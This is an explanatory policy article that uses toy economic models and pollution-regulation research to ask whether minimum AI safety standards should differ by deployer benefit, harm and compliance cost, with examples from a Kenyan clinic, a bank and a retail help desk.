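# Setting minimum AI safety standards when deployers gain very different amounts

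## What does it mean for the same AI to bring very different benefits?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that many organisations can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors rent out such models over the internet, so a small clinic and an investment bank can use the same one at the same price per page of text. Their benefits can still be very different. One may save some typing, while the other becomes able to do work it never had the staff for. The harm from mistakes also varies. A wrong answer may mean that a customer is refused a refund or that a child's illness goes undiagnosed, and the person harmed is often not the one who chose to use the model.

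Governments have started to write minimum safety rules for AI. Drafters must decide whom the rules bind and how strictly, including whether an organisation that gains a great deal from a model should have to meet the same standard as one that gains little. Regulators of medical devices have faced versions of this question for five decades. The question is harder for AI because a regulator can no longer tell from the product what the buyer will do with it.

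The *safety baseline* is the minimum level of safety that a rule requires before anyone may sell or use an AI system. The *provider* develops the system or model and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the firm, public body or state that uses it.

### A clinic, a bank and a help desk

Suppose three deployers rent the same model: a clinic with too few doctors, a large bank, and a retailer that runs a help desk.

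A real counterpart to the clinic is Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do elsewhere. While an officer types up a visit, AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the notes and flags possible errors. Michigan Public (2026) described an officer who heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. She said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. She credited the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

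Any gain at such a clinic goes mostly to patients, but its size is still unsettled. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely from Penda and OpenAI, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A later randomised trial followed 9,691 patients. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the AI-supported diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only about a hundred failures in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest improvement, and it used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind what the clinic could rent today. For the clinic, safety mainly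 takes up the time of its officers, who have to read the alerts and, as ReachMD noted, keep full responsibility for the decision, while patients bear the harm from errors.

At the bank, the model reads loan applications and drafts a recommendation on each. The bank gains most, because it spends less staff time on each loan and perhaps makes fewer bad loans, while customers get a quicker answer. The bank also pays for the checks, but its compliance department already does similar work. The people most exposed to a mistake are applicants the model wrongly marks as poor risks. They lose a mortgage, and the bank may never discover the error because it can't see whether they would have repaid. A bad loan, however, shows up in the bank's own accounts, so the bank has good reason to guard against that error even without a law.

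The retailer's model answers questions about deliveries and returns. The retailer saves wages, customers wait less, and most mistakes do little harm. Safety may cost no more than the wages of a person who takes over the difficult chats. Still, a customer might ask whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the model would then be giving safety advice that nobody tested.

### Whose gain, and whose harm

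*Captured benefit* is the part of a system's total benefit that goes to the deployer; the rest goes to patients, customers or the public. *External harm* is harm to people other than the deployer, such as the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused.

The statement that AI benefits some users more than others could mean that deployers capture different amounts, or that society as a whole gains different amounts. People also wrongly assume that a use that brings in little money must be harmless. Some invented figures show how much the deployer's gain, society's gain and the harm can differ.

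| Per 1,000 uses | Total benefit | Captured benefit | Expected external harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits | $20,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Loan applications | $20,000 | $18,000 | $5,000 |
| Help-desk chats | $1,500 | $1,000 | $50 |

The clinic is similar to the help desk in captured benefit, but closer to the bank in total benefit and harm. A lawmaker who was lenient with deployers that earn little from AI would group the clinic with the help desk, even though the expected harm per use is a hundred times as large at the clinic.

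*Compliance cost*, the cost of meeting a rule, complicates this further because only part of it grows with use. The wages of someone who checks each output grow with use, but legal advice, documentation and a first round of tests cost the same however often the deployer uses the system. Suppose the fixed part is $50,000 a year. A bank with a million applications pays five cents per application. A clinic with 10,000 visits pays $5 per visit, and since it captures only $1 per visit, it will switch the tool off unless somebody helps to pay. Yet over the year the tool would have produced $200,000 of benefit there and $50,000 of external harm. Even if the rule prevented none of that harm, everyone together would have been $100,000 better off if the clinic had complied and kept the tool running than if it had switched it off.

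### Who uses AI, and who gains from it

Most official figures don't show how large these differences are in practice, because they measure the share of firms that use AI, not what those firms gained from it.

AI adoption rises steeply with firm size. The OECD (2026) reports that 52.0% of large firms in its mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025, compared with 17.4% of small firms. In 2023 the shares were 30.4% and 7%, according to *SME AI adoption gap widens* from ICSB, an international small-business association. The gap grew from 23 to 35 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms, since large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 and three times as likely in 2025. In the United States, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With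 at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind larger ones in every country studied.

The bank and the retailer also belong to industries with very different rates of AI adoption. In the same Census data, 33.9% of firms in finance and insurance used AI in May 2026, compared with about 14% in retail. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put adoption at 50–60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. In the EU in 2025, adoption was more than 60% in information and communication but generally below 12% in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

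The spread between countries is at least as wide. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. These figures change quickly. Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37% within a year, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistical office. Finland's rose 17 points to 55%, and was 83% among firms with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The figures also depend on how the survey question is worded. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that groups big data analytics with AI, and in that survey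 Romania's rate is 22%.

Adoption may be low among small firms because they face obstacles or because they have little to gain, and there is some evidence for both. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) lists a lack of in-house expertise, implementation costs and legal uncertainty among the obstacles. But a euro-area study covered in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that smaller firms are also more likely to regard AI as irrelevant to their work. A lighter rule might help a firm that cannot afford legal advice, but it would not help one that has no use for AI.

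Figures on benefit are scarcer and inconsistent, and a high adoption rate is evidently a poor guide to gains. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

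Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity in EU firms by 4%, with medium and large firms getting most of the gain. Better-run firms tend to adopt AI sooner, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's effect. To isolate that effect, the researchers matched each EU firm with similar American firms and used the American adoption rate as a stand-in for the EU firm's own choice.

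In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 financial executives how AI had changed their firms' revenue and headcount. The answers imply productivity growth in 2025 of about 0.8% in high-skill services, especially finance, and about 0.4% in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction. When asked directly about productivity, the executives gave a higher average estimate of 1.8%.

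Small firms do not always gain least, however. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese online marketplace that built AI tools into the software its sellers already used, and charged them RMB 99 (about $14) a month after a free first month. Among sellers with annual sales below RMB 5 million, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers gained most in proportion. This figure comes from one marketplace and measures sales rather than productivity, so it is not directly comparable with the European 4%. The pattern by size probably ran the other way because the marketplace paid the fixed costs of building the models and fitting them to the sellers' software, so a five-person shop needed no engineers. Many of the European firms, whose data run from 2019 to 2024, would have had to do more of that work themselves. A provider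 could likewise pay the fixed part of the cost of complying with safety standards, so that small deployers do not have to.

Gains from AI depend on more than firm size. In *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports data on 124,000 small businesses. Regular AI users made that much more in their first year, while firms eight years old or more gained nothing. The gains can also differ in kind. In the preliminary findings of *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics*, small firms mainly gain sales at home and large firms gain exports. The same tool can even help one user and hurt another. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which entrepreneurs used an AI adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, while those who were struggling ended up worse off, because the two groups received much the same advice but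 chose different suggestions to follow.

Nearly all of these figures measure captured benefit or something close to it. A firm's books show productivity and sales but not a customer's shorter wait. The Kenyan trial is unusual because it followed the people being served.

External harm is even harder to quantify. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) states that AI's benefits remain concentrated in a handful of countries and corporations, while disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling disproportionately affect developing countries. It also describes these harms as under-documented, which makes it difficult to say how disproportionate they are.

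### Three kinds of rule

A *uniform rule* sets the same requirements for everyone it covers, so the clinic, the bank and the retailer would all run the same tests. A *tiered rule* sorts firms, models or systems into classes and requires more of the higher classes. Tiers by firm size would put the bank above the clinic. Under a *use-based rule*, the requirements depend on what the deployer does with the system. Diagnosis and lending would face strict checks, while answering delivery questions would face light ones, even though all three run on the same model.

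None of these groups deployers by how much they gain. Firm size comes closest but is a poor proxy for gains, because the smallest sellers on the Chinese marketplace gained the most in proportion, while the small firms in the European data gained the least.

Real laws mix the types. The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts systems into tiers, mostly by use. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan describes an outright ban on AI-driven social scoring at one end and heavy supervision of higher-risk systems below it. He objects that the costs reach young companies before anyone knows what the technology can do. Within a tier, most of the Act's requirements are the same for everyone. The Act also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, however their customers use them.

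## When do different benefits call for different safety levels?

The clinic, the bank and the help desk gain different amounts from the same AI model. Whether they should also meet different safety baselines depends on what safety costs them, and mainly on whether that cost rises with the gain. A small economic model with three cases illustrates this. All its numbers are invented and can be read as thousands of dollars a year.

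### Case 1: safety costs every deployer the same

Suppose a safety level of *s* costs the deployer *s* and leaves external harm of 100/*s*, so doubling safety halves the harm. Society bears both the cost and the harm, so the lawmaker wants to minimize *s* + 100/*s*.

At *s* = 5, safety costs 5 and harm is 20, for a total of 25. The total is also 25 at *s* = 20, where the deployer overspends on safety. The lowest total is 20, at *s* = 10. Raising *s* from 9 to 10 costs 1 and prevents 1.11 of harm, so it is worth doing. Raising it from 10 to 11 also costs 1 but prevents only 0.91.

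The deployer's benefit doesn't affect the best safety level in this calculation. If total benefit is *b*, society's net gain is *b* − *s* − 100/*s*, and *b* adds the same amount at every safety level. A bank that gains 1,000 and a shop that gains 30 should therefore both be at *s* = 10. Benefit does determine who should deploy at all, because society has a net gain only if *b* is more than 20.

The economics of accident law rests on the same distinction. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, judged liability rules by the benefits people get from their activities minus the costs of accidents and accident prevention. Drivers decide separately how carefully to drive and how much to drive. According to the paper, a person should increase an activity only until the benefit of doing a little more equals the accident losses it adds.

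A safety baseline controls how much care firms take but not how much they deploy, so two errors remain even at *s* = 10. Suppose deployment produces a total gain of 15, all of which goes to the firm. The firm pays 10 for safety and has 5 left, so it deploys. Other people bear harm of 10, so society loses 5 overall. Shavell (2024) finds the same flaw in the negligence rule. People who take proper care do not pay for the harm they still cause, so they have too little reason to avoid dangerous activities.

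The earlier clinic example illustrates the opposite error. If the clinic captures only 8 of a total gain of 55, it will not pay 10 for safety, and society forgoes a net gain of 35.

Charging deployers for the remaining harm would correct the first error, whether the money went to the victims or to the treasury. The firm would stay out because its costs would be 20 and its gain only 15. But the same charge would give the clinic even more reason to stay out, since its costs would also be 20 and its gain only 8. The clinic needs a subsidy, and slightly more than 2 would be enough without the charge. If nobody will pay the subsidy, a standard just under 8 would also bring the clinic in, and society would still gain about 34. So there can be a case for leniency even here, but it rests on the clinic capturing so little of the tool's value rather than on the size of that value.

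### Case 2: safety reduces the benefit itself

Some safety measures cost little in wages but make the system less useful. Suppose each unit of safety takes away 2% of the deployer's benefit, *b*. The lawmaker now wants the safety level *s* that minimizes 0.02*bs* + 100/*s*.

For a deployer with a benefit of 50, a unit of safety still costs 1, so the best level is still 10 and the total is 20. For a deployer with a benefit of 200, a unit costs 4, so the best level is 5, where safety costs 20 and harm is 20, for a total of 40. Quadrupling the benefit halves the best safety level, because *s* equals the square root of 100/(0.02*b*). With a standard tailored to each, the two deployers together cost society 60.

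The deployer that gains more gets the lower standard because each unit of safety destroys four times as much value for it as for the other deployer. It can bear more safety, as the common view holds, but a lawmaker who swapped the two standards for that reason would raise the total from 60 to 75.

One standard for both gives a total of 5*s* + 200/*s*, which reaches its minimum of 63.2 at *s* = 6.3. This is about 5% higher than the total under well-chosen tailored standards, and much lower than under badly chosen ones. *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies* (Newell and Stavins, 2000) makes the same point about pollution, that tailoring cuts costs only if the sources that can reduce emissions cheaply face the stricter limits.

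The loss is small because moderate errors in *s* raise social cost only slightly. Setting *s* at 6.3 instead of 10 raises the low-benefit deployer's social cost from 20 to 22.1, and setting it at 6.3 instead of 5 raises the high-benefit deployer's from 40 to 41.1. Larger differences between deployers increase the loss, but it also depends on whether the deployers that gain most are the ones that could do most harm.

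| Benefits of the two deployers | Harm from each | Best separate levels | Total if tailored | Total with best single standard | Extra cost of single standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 200 | 100/*s* and 100/*s* | 10 and 5 | 60 | 63.2 | 5% |
| 50 and 5,000 | 100/*s* and 100/*s* | 10 and 1 | 220 | 284 | 29% |
| 50 and 200 | 100/*s* and 400/*s* | 10 and 10 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 50 and 200 | 400/*s* and 100/*s* | 20 and 5 | 80 | 100 | 25% |

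When harm rises in proportion to benefit, a single standard works as well as separate standards for each deployer. For example, one deployer may be a larger copy of another, with four times the customers, benefit and harm. Size alone is therefore no reason for a lower standard; the appropriate level depends on benefit relative to potential harm. A single standard does much worse when the deployer that gains least could do the most harm. *Spatial Heterogeneity and the Choice of Instruments to Control Nonpoint Pollution* (Wu and Babcock, 2001) likewise identifies correlation as one of the factors that determine how well uniform taxes and standards on farm chemicals perform.

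The extra cost also depends on the mix of deployers. If there are nine deployers with a benefit of 50 for every one with a benefit of 200, the extra cost in the first row falls from 5% to under 4%, because the best single standard is then close to what most of them need.

These figures also assume that every deployer only just meets the standard, although deployers are free to exceed a minimum. Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman (2004), in *Prices versus Quantities Reconsidered*, point out that most economic studies make this assumption about pollution limits. In practice, a limit may restrict only the most productive firms while the others pollute less than it allows, which makes uniform limits more efficient than economists had thought. In the AI example, if the deployer with a benefit of 50 bears all the harm from its own mistakes, much as a bank bears the losses on its bad loans, it will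 choose *s* = 10 without any law. The lawmaker can then set the minimum at 5 for everyone, and the total is 60, the same as with tailored standards.

### What pollution control shows about uneven costs

Economists have estimated the cost of uniform rules most thoroughly for pollution, where old and new plants can pay very different amounts to remove a tonne of the same pollutant. Newell and Stavins estimated the cost of cutting total nitrogen oxide emissions from power plants in the eastern United States by 53%. Holding every plant to the same limit per unit of fuel burned would cost $1,990 million, and requiring every plant to cut by the same percentage would cost $1,750 million. The cheapest way of dividing the same total cut among the plants would cost $980 million, 51% less than the uniform limit.

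Their formula for that last comparison gives the share of cost that the cheapest allocation saves as 1 − 1/(1 + α + β), where α measures how much plants differ in their initial emissions and β measures how much they differ in the ease of cutting them. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean. For these plants α was about 0.10 and β about 0.68, which gives a saving of 44%. If all plants were alike, α and β would both be zero and the cheapest allocation would save nothing.

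Newell and Stavins cite a 1985 review by Tietenberg of ten analyses of air pollution control, in which conventional regulation cost between 1.1 and 22 times as much as the cheapest alternative. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% in Case 2, because they count only what polluters pay, while the 5% is a share of safety costs and harm together. The cheapest allocation also comes from a fee or tradable permits, which let each plant decide how much to cut, so the regulator doesn't need to know any plant's costs. Someone who writes a separate standard for each deployer does need to know each deployer's costs.

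A uniform rule does not necessarily cause a large loss, even when firms differ greatly. Doole and Pannell (2011), in *Empirical evaluation of nonpoint pollution policies under agent heterogeneity*, modelled 498 dairy farms in New Zealand whose nitrates leach into the Waikato River. They compared an equal percentage cut for every farm with cuts tailored to each farm to minimise total cost. The tailored cuts were cheaper, but not by much. An equal percentage cut requires the largest reductions from intensive farms, which happened to be the farms that could, on average, make them more cheaply.

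Penalties can also soften a uniform rule. A firm will usually comply only if that is cheaper than the expected penalty, so a carefully chosen penalty lets the firms with the highest compliance costs opt out. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* doubts that this works well in practice, arguing that enforcement agencies tend to give more weight to the benefits of compliance than to its costs. Another problem for AI is that a firm that opts out still exposes other people to the harm.

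### Case 3: the harm differs by use

Now suppose safety again costs *s* for everyone, but the harm differs. The best level is 10 for a use with harm of 100/*s* and 20 for one with harm of 400/*s*. If each use has its own best level, cost and harm total 60. The best single standard is 15.8, which raises the total to 63.2. These totals are the same as in Case 2, so a uniform rule is as wasteful when harm differs fourfold as when benefit does.

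Harm is nevertheless the stronger reason to differentiate, partly because it affects the right safety level in all three cases, while benefit affects it only when safety reduces the benefit. Before sorting deployers by benefit, a lawmaker has to establish that the safety measure reduces that benefit. If it doesn't, the lower standard for high-benefit deployers is a mistake.

Harm also probably varies more than benefit. In the invented figures, the clinic's harm per use was 100 times the help desk's, but its total benefit was only about 13 times as large. If the model has the same hundredfold difference, with harm of 100/*s* and 10,000/*s*, the best levels are 10 and 100, and the tailored total is 220. The best single standard is 71, which raises the total to 284. Most of the waste is at the low-harm deployer, which spends 71 on safety instead of 10. If it gains only 50 from the system, it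 will give the system up.

Mistakes about harm are also less likely to be discovered. A deployer that faces too strict a standard loses money and will complain to its regulator, but an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused may never learn that a model was involved.

Kolstad (1987), in *Uniformity versus differentiation in regulating externalities*, examined the choice between uniform and differentiated rules for external harms in general. *Chapter 8 Regulation Across Space*, lecture notes on Kolstad's later textbook, gives a simple example. Two firms save the same amount by polluting, but pollution from one of them does more damage where people live. If both pay the same fee per tonne, both emit the same amount, which is too much for the more harmful firm and too little for the other. The best single fee minimizes the combined loss from the two firms but can't eliminate either firm's share.

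The notes also describe a compromise, in which a regulator divides a region into zones and charges one fee within each. The equivalent for AI is a tiered rule based on harm. Suppose four uses have harms of 100/*s*, 400/*s*, 2,500/*s* and 10,000/*s*. Four tailored standards give a total of 360, and a single standard gives 456. With one tier for the two safer uses and another for the two more dangerous ones, the total is 379. Two tiers thus avoid about four-fifths of the waste from a single standard, provided the lawmaker puts each use in the right tier.

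The main evidence against all this comes from *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010), which simulated sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from American power plants. The benefit of removing a tonne differed between states by a factor of up to 5.7, yet the best uniform national price on pollution lost only $114 million of a possible $59.7 billion in benefits, or 0.2%.

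They explain that the loss depends on how much the harm varies and how much polluters would change their behaviour if the price were right for their state. Plants had few cheap ways left to cut emissions at prices near the best national one, so a somewhat higher or lower price would have changed their emissions very little and hardly mattered. The same could be true of AI if the useful safety measures are few and cheap. The clinic and the help desk might then adopt nearly the same measures under any sensible rule.

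The 0.2% should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. It is a share of the policy's very large benefits, whereas the 51% for nitrogen oxides was a share of compliance cost. More importantly, a single price is more flexible than a single standard, because plants that can cut emissions cheaply cut more and the others cut less. An AI safety baseline that requires the same tests of everyone lacks this flexibility. Still, *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources* makes explicit that differentiating by harm is sure to be an improvement only if the regulator knows the harms and costs.

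Sometimes a regulator can vary only part of a rule from case to case. Amundsen, Hansen and Whitta-Jacobsen (2018), in *Regulation of Location-Specific Externalities*, studied small polluters such as farms, whose emissions do more damage near towns or fragile ecosystems. An inspector can check that a farm near a lake has better equipment, but a special tax on that farm's fertiliser is harder to enforce because the farmer can buy from a neighbour who pays a lower tax. They found that regulators should generally use both equipment standards that vary with local damage and a uniform restriction on inputs such as fertiliser. A general-purpose model is like the fertiliser in that the same product goes to users who could do very different amounts of harm with it.

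### Which case fits testing, review, refusals and delay?

*Testing* mostly belongs in Case 1. A given set of tests takes the same staff and computing time however much the deployer earns from the system. But the cost per use falls as volume rises, as it does with drinking water. Banzhaf and Chupp cite work by Dinan, Cropper and Portney, who found that uniform water standards could cost some American households up to $774 a year, because small water systems divide the cost of treatment among fewer customers. Small AI deployers are in a similar position, which is the usual argument for exempting them.

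Another solution is to share the tests, which can justify a higher standard. Suppose 100 deployers use the same model, each with harm of 100/*s*. If each does its own testing, the best level is 10 and the total for all of them is 2,000. If the provider can test once for everybody, the lawmaker minimizes *s* + 10,000/*s*, so the best level rises to 100 and the total falls to 200. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the provider's tests apply to every use. A test on textbook medical questions may reveal little about how the model handles hurried notes from a clinic in Nairobi.

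*Human review* is also close to Case 1. At the Kenyan clinics, an officer takes about as long to read an alert about a cold as one about a heart defect. The deployer's gain then affects whether the system is still worth running after paying for review. In the invented figures, the bank captures $18 per loan application, so it could pay a reviewer $3 for each and keep $15. The retailer captures only $1 per chat, so it would switch the system off. Spending $3 to check a chat whose expected harm is five cents would also cost society more than it saved. That low expected harm, rather than the retailer's low profit, is a reason to exempt the help desk from full review.

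*Refusals* come closer to Case 2. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests takes 1 from a deployer that gains 50 and 4 from one that gains 200 if the blocked requests are of average value, but often they won't be. A filter against dangerous biology will seldom block a shoe shop's requests but could block a vaccine laboratory's every day. An average refusal rate hides this difference, just as Doole and Pannell got very different cost estimates when they replaced their 498 farms with one average farm. A harmful answer could also do great damage at the laboratory, so its large benefit alone doesn't justify a weaker filter. The differences in benefit and potential harm may cancel out, as in the third row of the table.

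Delay is the clearest example of a loss that grows with a system's benefit. Waiting a month forgoes about 4 in benefit if the system is worth 50 a year and about 17 if it is worth 200. The wait also postpones the harm, so society loses only the benefit minus the harm. In the invented figures, that is $15,000 for every 1,000 clinic visits without the tool and $1,450 for every 1,000 help-desk chats. This loss has to be weighed against the value of whatever the provider finds and fixes in the meantime. If a month of waiting would prevent the same amount of later harm in both places, the clinic should wait less than the help desk. But mistakes do far more harm at the clinic, so fixing a flaw before launch is probably worth more there.

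Which case a measure falls into can also depend on its design. If a filter blocks the laboratory and there is no way around it, the laboratory loses the research, and that loss may be enormous. If the provider verifies the laboratory's identity and then unblocks the functions for it, the burden is mainly the identity check and monitoring how the laboratory uses its access. That burden is about the same for a laboratory with a billion-dollar vaccine as for one with a minor project, so the size of the benefit is no longer a reason for a different standard.

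## What speaks for one standard for everyone?

Tailored standards did better than a single one in the earlier examples because the lawmaker knew what each deployer gained, what safety cost it and how much harm it could do. Real regulators have to estimate all three, often from what the firms tell them. Most arguments for a uniform rule start from this lack of knowledge.

### Deployers can overstate their benefit

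Of the two deployers that lose 2% of their benefit with each unit of safety, the one with a benefit of 50 should be at a safety level of 10, and the one with a benefit of 200 at a level of 5. If the regulator asks them for their benefits, the first has good reason to say 200 as well. The lie reduces the benefit it loses to safety from 10 to 5 but raises the harm to other people from 10 to 20. With both deployers at level 5, lost benefit and harm total 65, so tailoring does slightly worse than the best single standard, which gives a total of 63.2.

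If there are nine low-benefit deployers for every high-benefit one, the single standard is better as soon as two of the nine lie.

A regulator would struggle to catch firms that misreport their gains from AI. A bank's accounts show its profit but not how much of it came from AI, and even firms with no reason to exaggerate are poor judges of their own gains. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues put their productivity gain at more than twice what their own answers on revenue and headcount implied.

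The regulator could avoid this problem by charging for permission to use the lower standard, and it wouldn't have to ask deployers how much they gain. Working at 5 instead of 10 saves the low-benefit deployer 5 and the high-benefit deployer 20. If permission costs 10, only the high-benefit deployer, which gains 200, will buy it.

But such a fee sorts deployers by the benefit they capture themselves. Suppose a clinic's tool produces a benefit of 200 and the clinic captures 10 of it. The lower standard would be worth 20 to the clinic and its patients together but only 1 to the clinic alone, so the clinic wouldn't pay the fee. The regulator would also be selling permission to expose other people to more harm, which few legislatures would want to defend.

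### Why a firm might hide that safety is cheap

Firms can also mislead a regulator through their actions. *The Strategic Benefits of Uniform Environmental Standards* (Heyes and Simons, 2010) studies firms that avoid a cheap way of complying because the regulator would later hold them to a stricter standard if they used it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the law requires basic safety checks, which cost a firm 10 a year. Full checks would prevent another 20 of harm but would cost 40, so the extra 30 isn't worth spending. One firm then finds a better method, perhaps a filter that stops harmful answers without disrupting ordinary work. With it, basic checks cost 8 and full checks cost 16.

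If the regulator can set a standard for each firm, it will see that the new method lets this firm prevent 20 of harm for an extra 8, and the next year it will require full checks. The firm saves 2 in the first year, then pays 16 instead of 10 in every later year. A firm that expects this keeps the old method, and society misses a yearly gain of 14, which is 20 less harm minus 6 more in cost.

Now suppose the regulator sets one standard for 100 firms, based on their average cost. The discovery lowers the average extra cost of full checks from 30 to 29.78. That is still more than 20, so the standard stays the same, and the firm can use the new method and save 2 a year. The standard would rise only once 46 firms had adopted the method, and no single firm's decision is likely to trigger that rise.

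In this example, society gains only 2 a year from the firm's discovery instead of 14, because the firm keeps to basic checks when it could cheaply do more. Heyes and Simons describe uniformity as only a partial remedy. If few firms would hide their methods, separate standards are better.

In an earlier paper, *The Ambiguous Case for Letting Regulators Tailor Standards*, Heyes identified settings where equal treatment is definitely desirable, others where it is definitely undesirable, and some where the answer is unclear. According to Ken Simons's RPI profile, much depends on the industry and its technology, the social costs of pollution and lost output, and how firms and regulators actually behave.

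The argument also depends on the number of firms. If only three firms shared the standard in the example, the second to adopt the new method would bring the average extra cost down to about 15 and trigger full checks for all three. That firm would have the same reason to hide the method as under separate standards. The argument therefore applies better to the many thousands of firms that deploy AI than to the handful that build the most capable models.

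### When the regulator misjudges the costs

Rules that vary with harm can also go wrong if the regulator misjudges what safety will cost. Meredith Fowlie and Nicholas Muller tested this in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, using data from a large American emissions trading programme. In such programmes, power plants and factories pay the same permit price per tonne wherever they are. Fowlie and Muller estimated what would have happened if the price had varied with local damage.

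Differentiated trading always helps a regulator with perfect information, but Fowlie and Muller's 2013 working paper found that it would have left society worse off than the actual programme, because cutting emissions cost more than expected. In the published 2019 version, they say more cautiously that undifferentiated trading can do better when costs exceed expectations. Even with higher costs, a tax that varied with damage remained better than a uniform one, because a plant that pays a tax can cut less when cutting proves expensive, whereas a trading programme fixes the quantity in advance.

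In the earlier AI example, a single standard can also do better than tailored ones. Two uses have harms of 100/*s* and 400/*s*, where *s* is the level of safety, and the lawmaker sets standards of 10 and 20, expecting each unit of safety to cost 1. Suppose safety at the more dangerous use turns out to cost 3 per unit. The best level for that use is then 11.5, which is closer to the single standard of 15.8 than to the tailored standard of 20. The total cost and harm for the two uses is 100 under the tailored standards and about 95 under the single one. If the deployers instead paid for the harm they caused, they would choose levels of 10 and 11.5, and the total would be about 89.

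In this example, however, the single standard is better only if safety at the more dangerous use costs at least 1.8 times what the lawmaker expected. If the harms differ a hundredfold, as between the clinic and the help desk, the cost would have to be more than three times the estimate. Uncertainty about the cost is therefore a reason to ignore moderate differences in harm, but a poor reason to ignore very large ones.

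### Testing before release when beliefs differ

Providers and regulators may also disagree about how dangerous a system is, and a regulator can't see what a provider believes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows how one rule can work for providers with very different beliefs. In its model, a developer can release a system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger group makes the trial more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but each extra user raises that likelihood by less than the one before. In a second period, the system either goes to everyone or comes off the market.

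Suppose 100,000 people could use a system. Each would gain $10 from it per period and would pay the developer that much. The regulator thinks there is an even chance that each user causes $40 of harm to others, and otherwise none. Expected harm is $20 per user, so releasing the system to everyone would cost society a net $10 per user.

A trial also loses $10 per user, but it may show that the system is harmless. If the chance of finding out is the square root of the share of people in the trial, the best trial has 6,250 users. It costs society $62,500 and has a one in four chance of showing whether the system is harmless. An answer is worth $500,000 on average, because half the time it allows a release worth $1 million. The trial is therefore worth $125,000, twice its cost.

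A developer that bears none of the harm would simply release the system to everyone. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, but here a tax runs into trouble:

- **A tax on actual harm.** A developer that puts the chance of harm at 10% expects to pay $4 per user. It earns $10, so it still releases the system to everyone.
- **A tax on expected harm.** If the regulator charges $20 per user in advance, the developer will run a trial first. But it is confident that the trial will go well, so it expects more from it than the regulator does and tests on 20,250 people.

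The regulator could adjust the second tax for each developer's optimism if it knew how optimistic each one was. But if it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

A limit of 6,250 users avoids the problem. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants a trial of at least that size, so they all go up to the limit. The regulator then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this approach gives the best possible outcome in their model and still works when a developer could not pay for all the damage it caused.

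However, that outcome is best only by the regulator's own beliefs, and a regulator that exaggerates the danger will hold back useful systems. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much users benefit, so it does not solve the problem of overstated benefits. A developer could release its system to everyone without a trial if it convinced the regulator that each user gained $25.

The limit also depends on each system's benefit and harm, so all systems would go through the same procedure but get different limits. The second stage is useful only if the regulator can reverse a release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall downloaded copies. As Guerreiro and colleagues note, the regulator can only permit or forbid an irreversible release.

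Some companies already restrict early access, though no law requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, partly to learn about its risks.

### Lobbying and enforcement

A tiered rule gives firms a reason to argue that their products belong in a lower class, since that may save them more than making the products safer would. A single rule removes that incentive. Classes also need definitions, which can be hard to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because providers couldn't tell from the old one whether their systems qualified.

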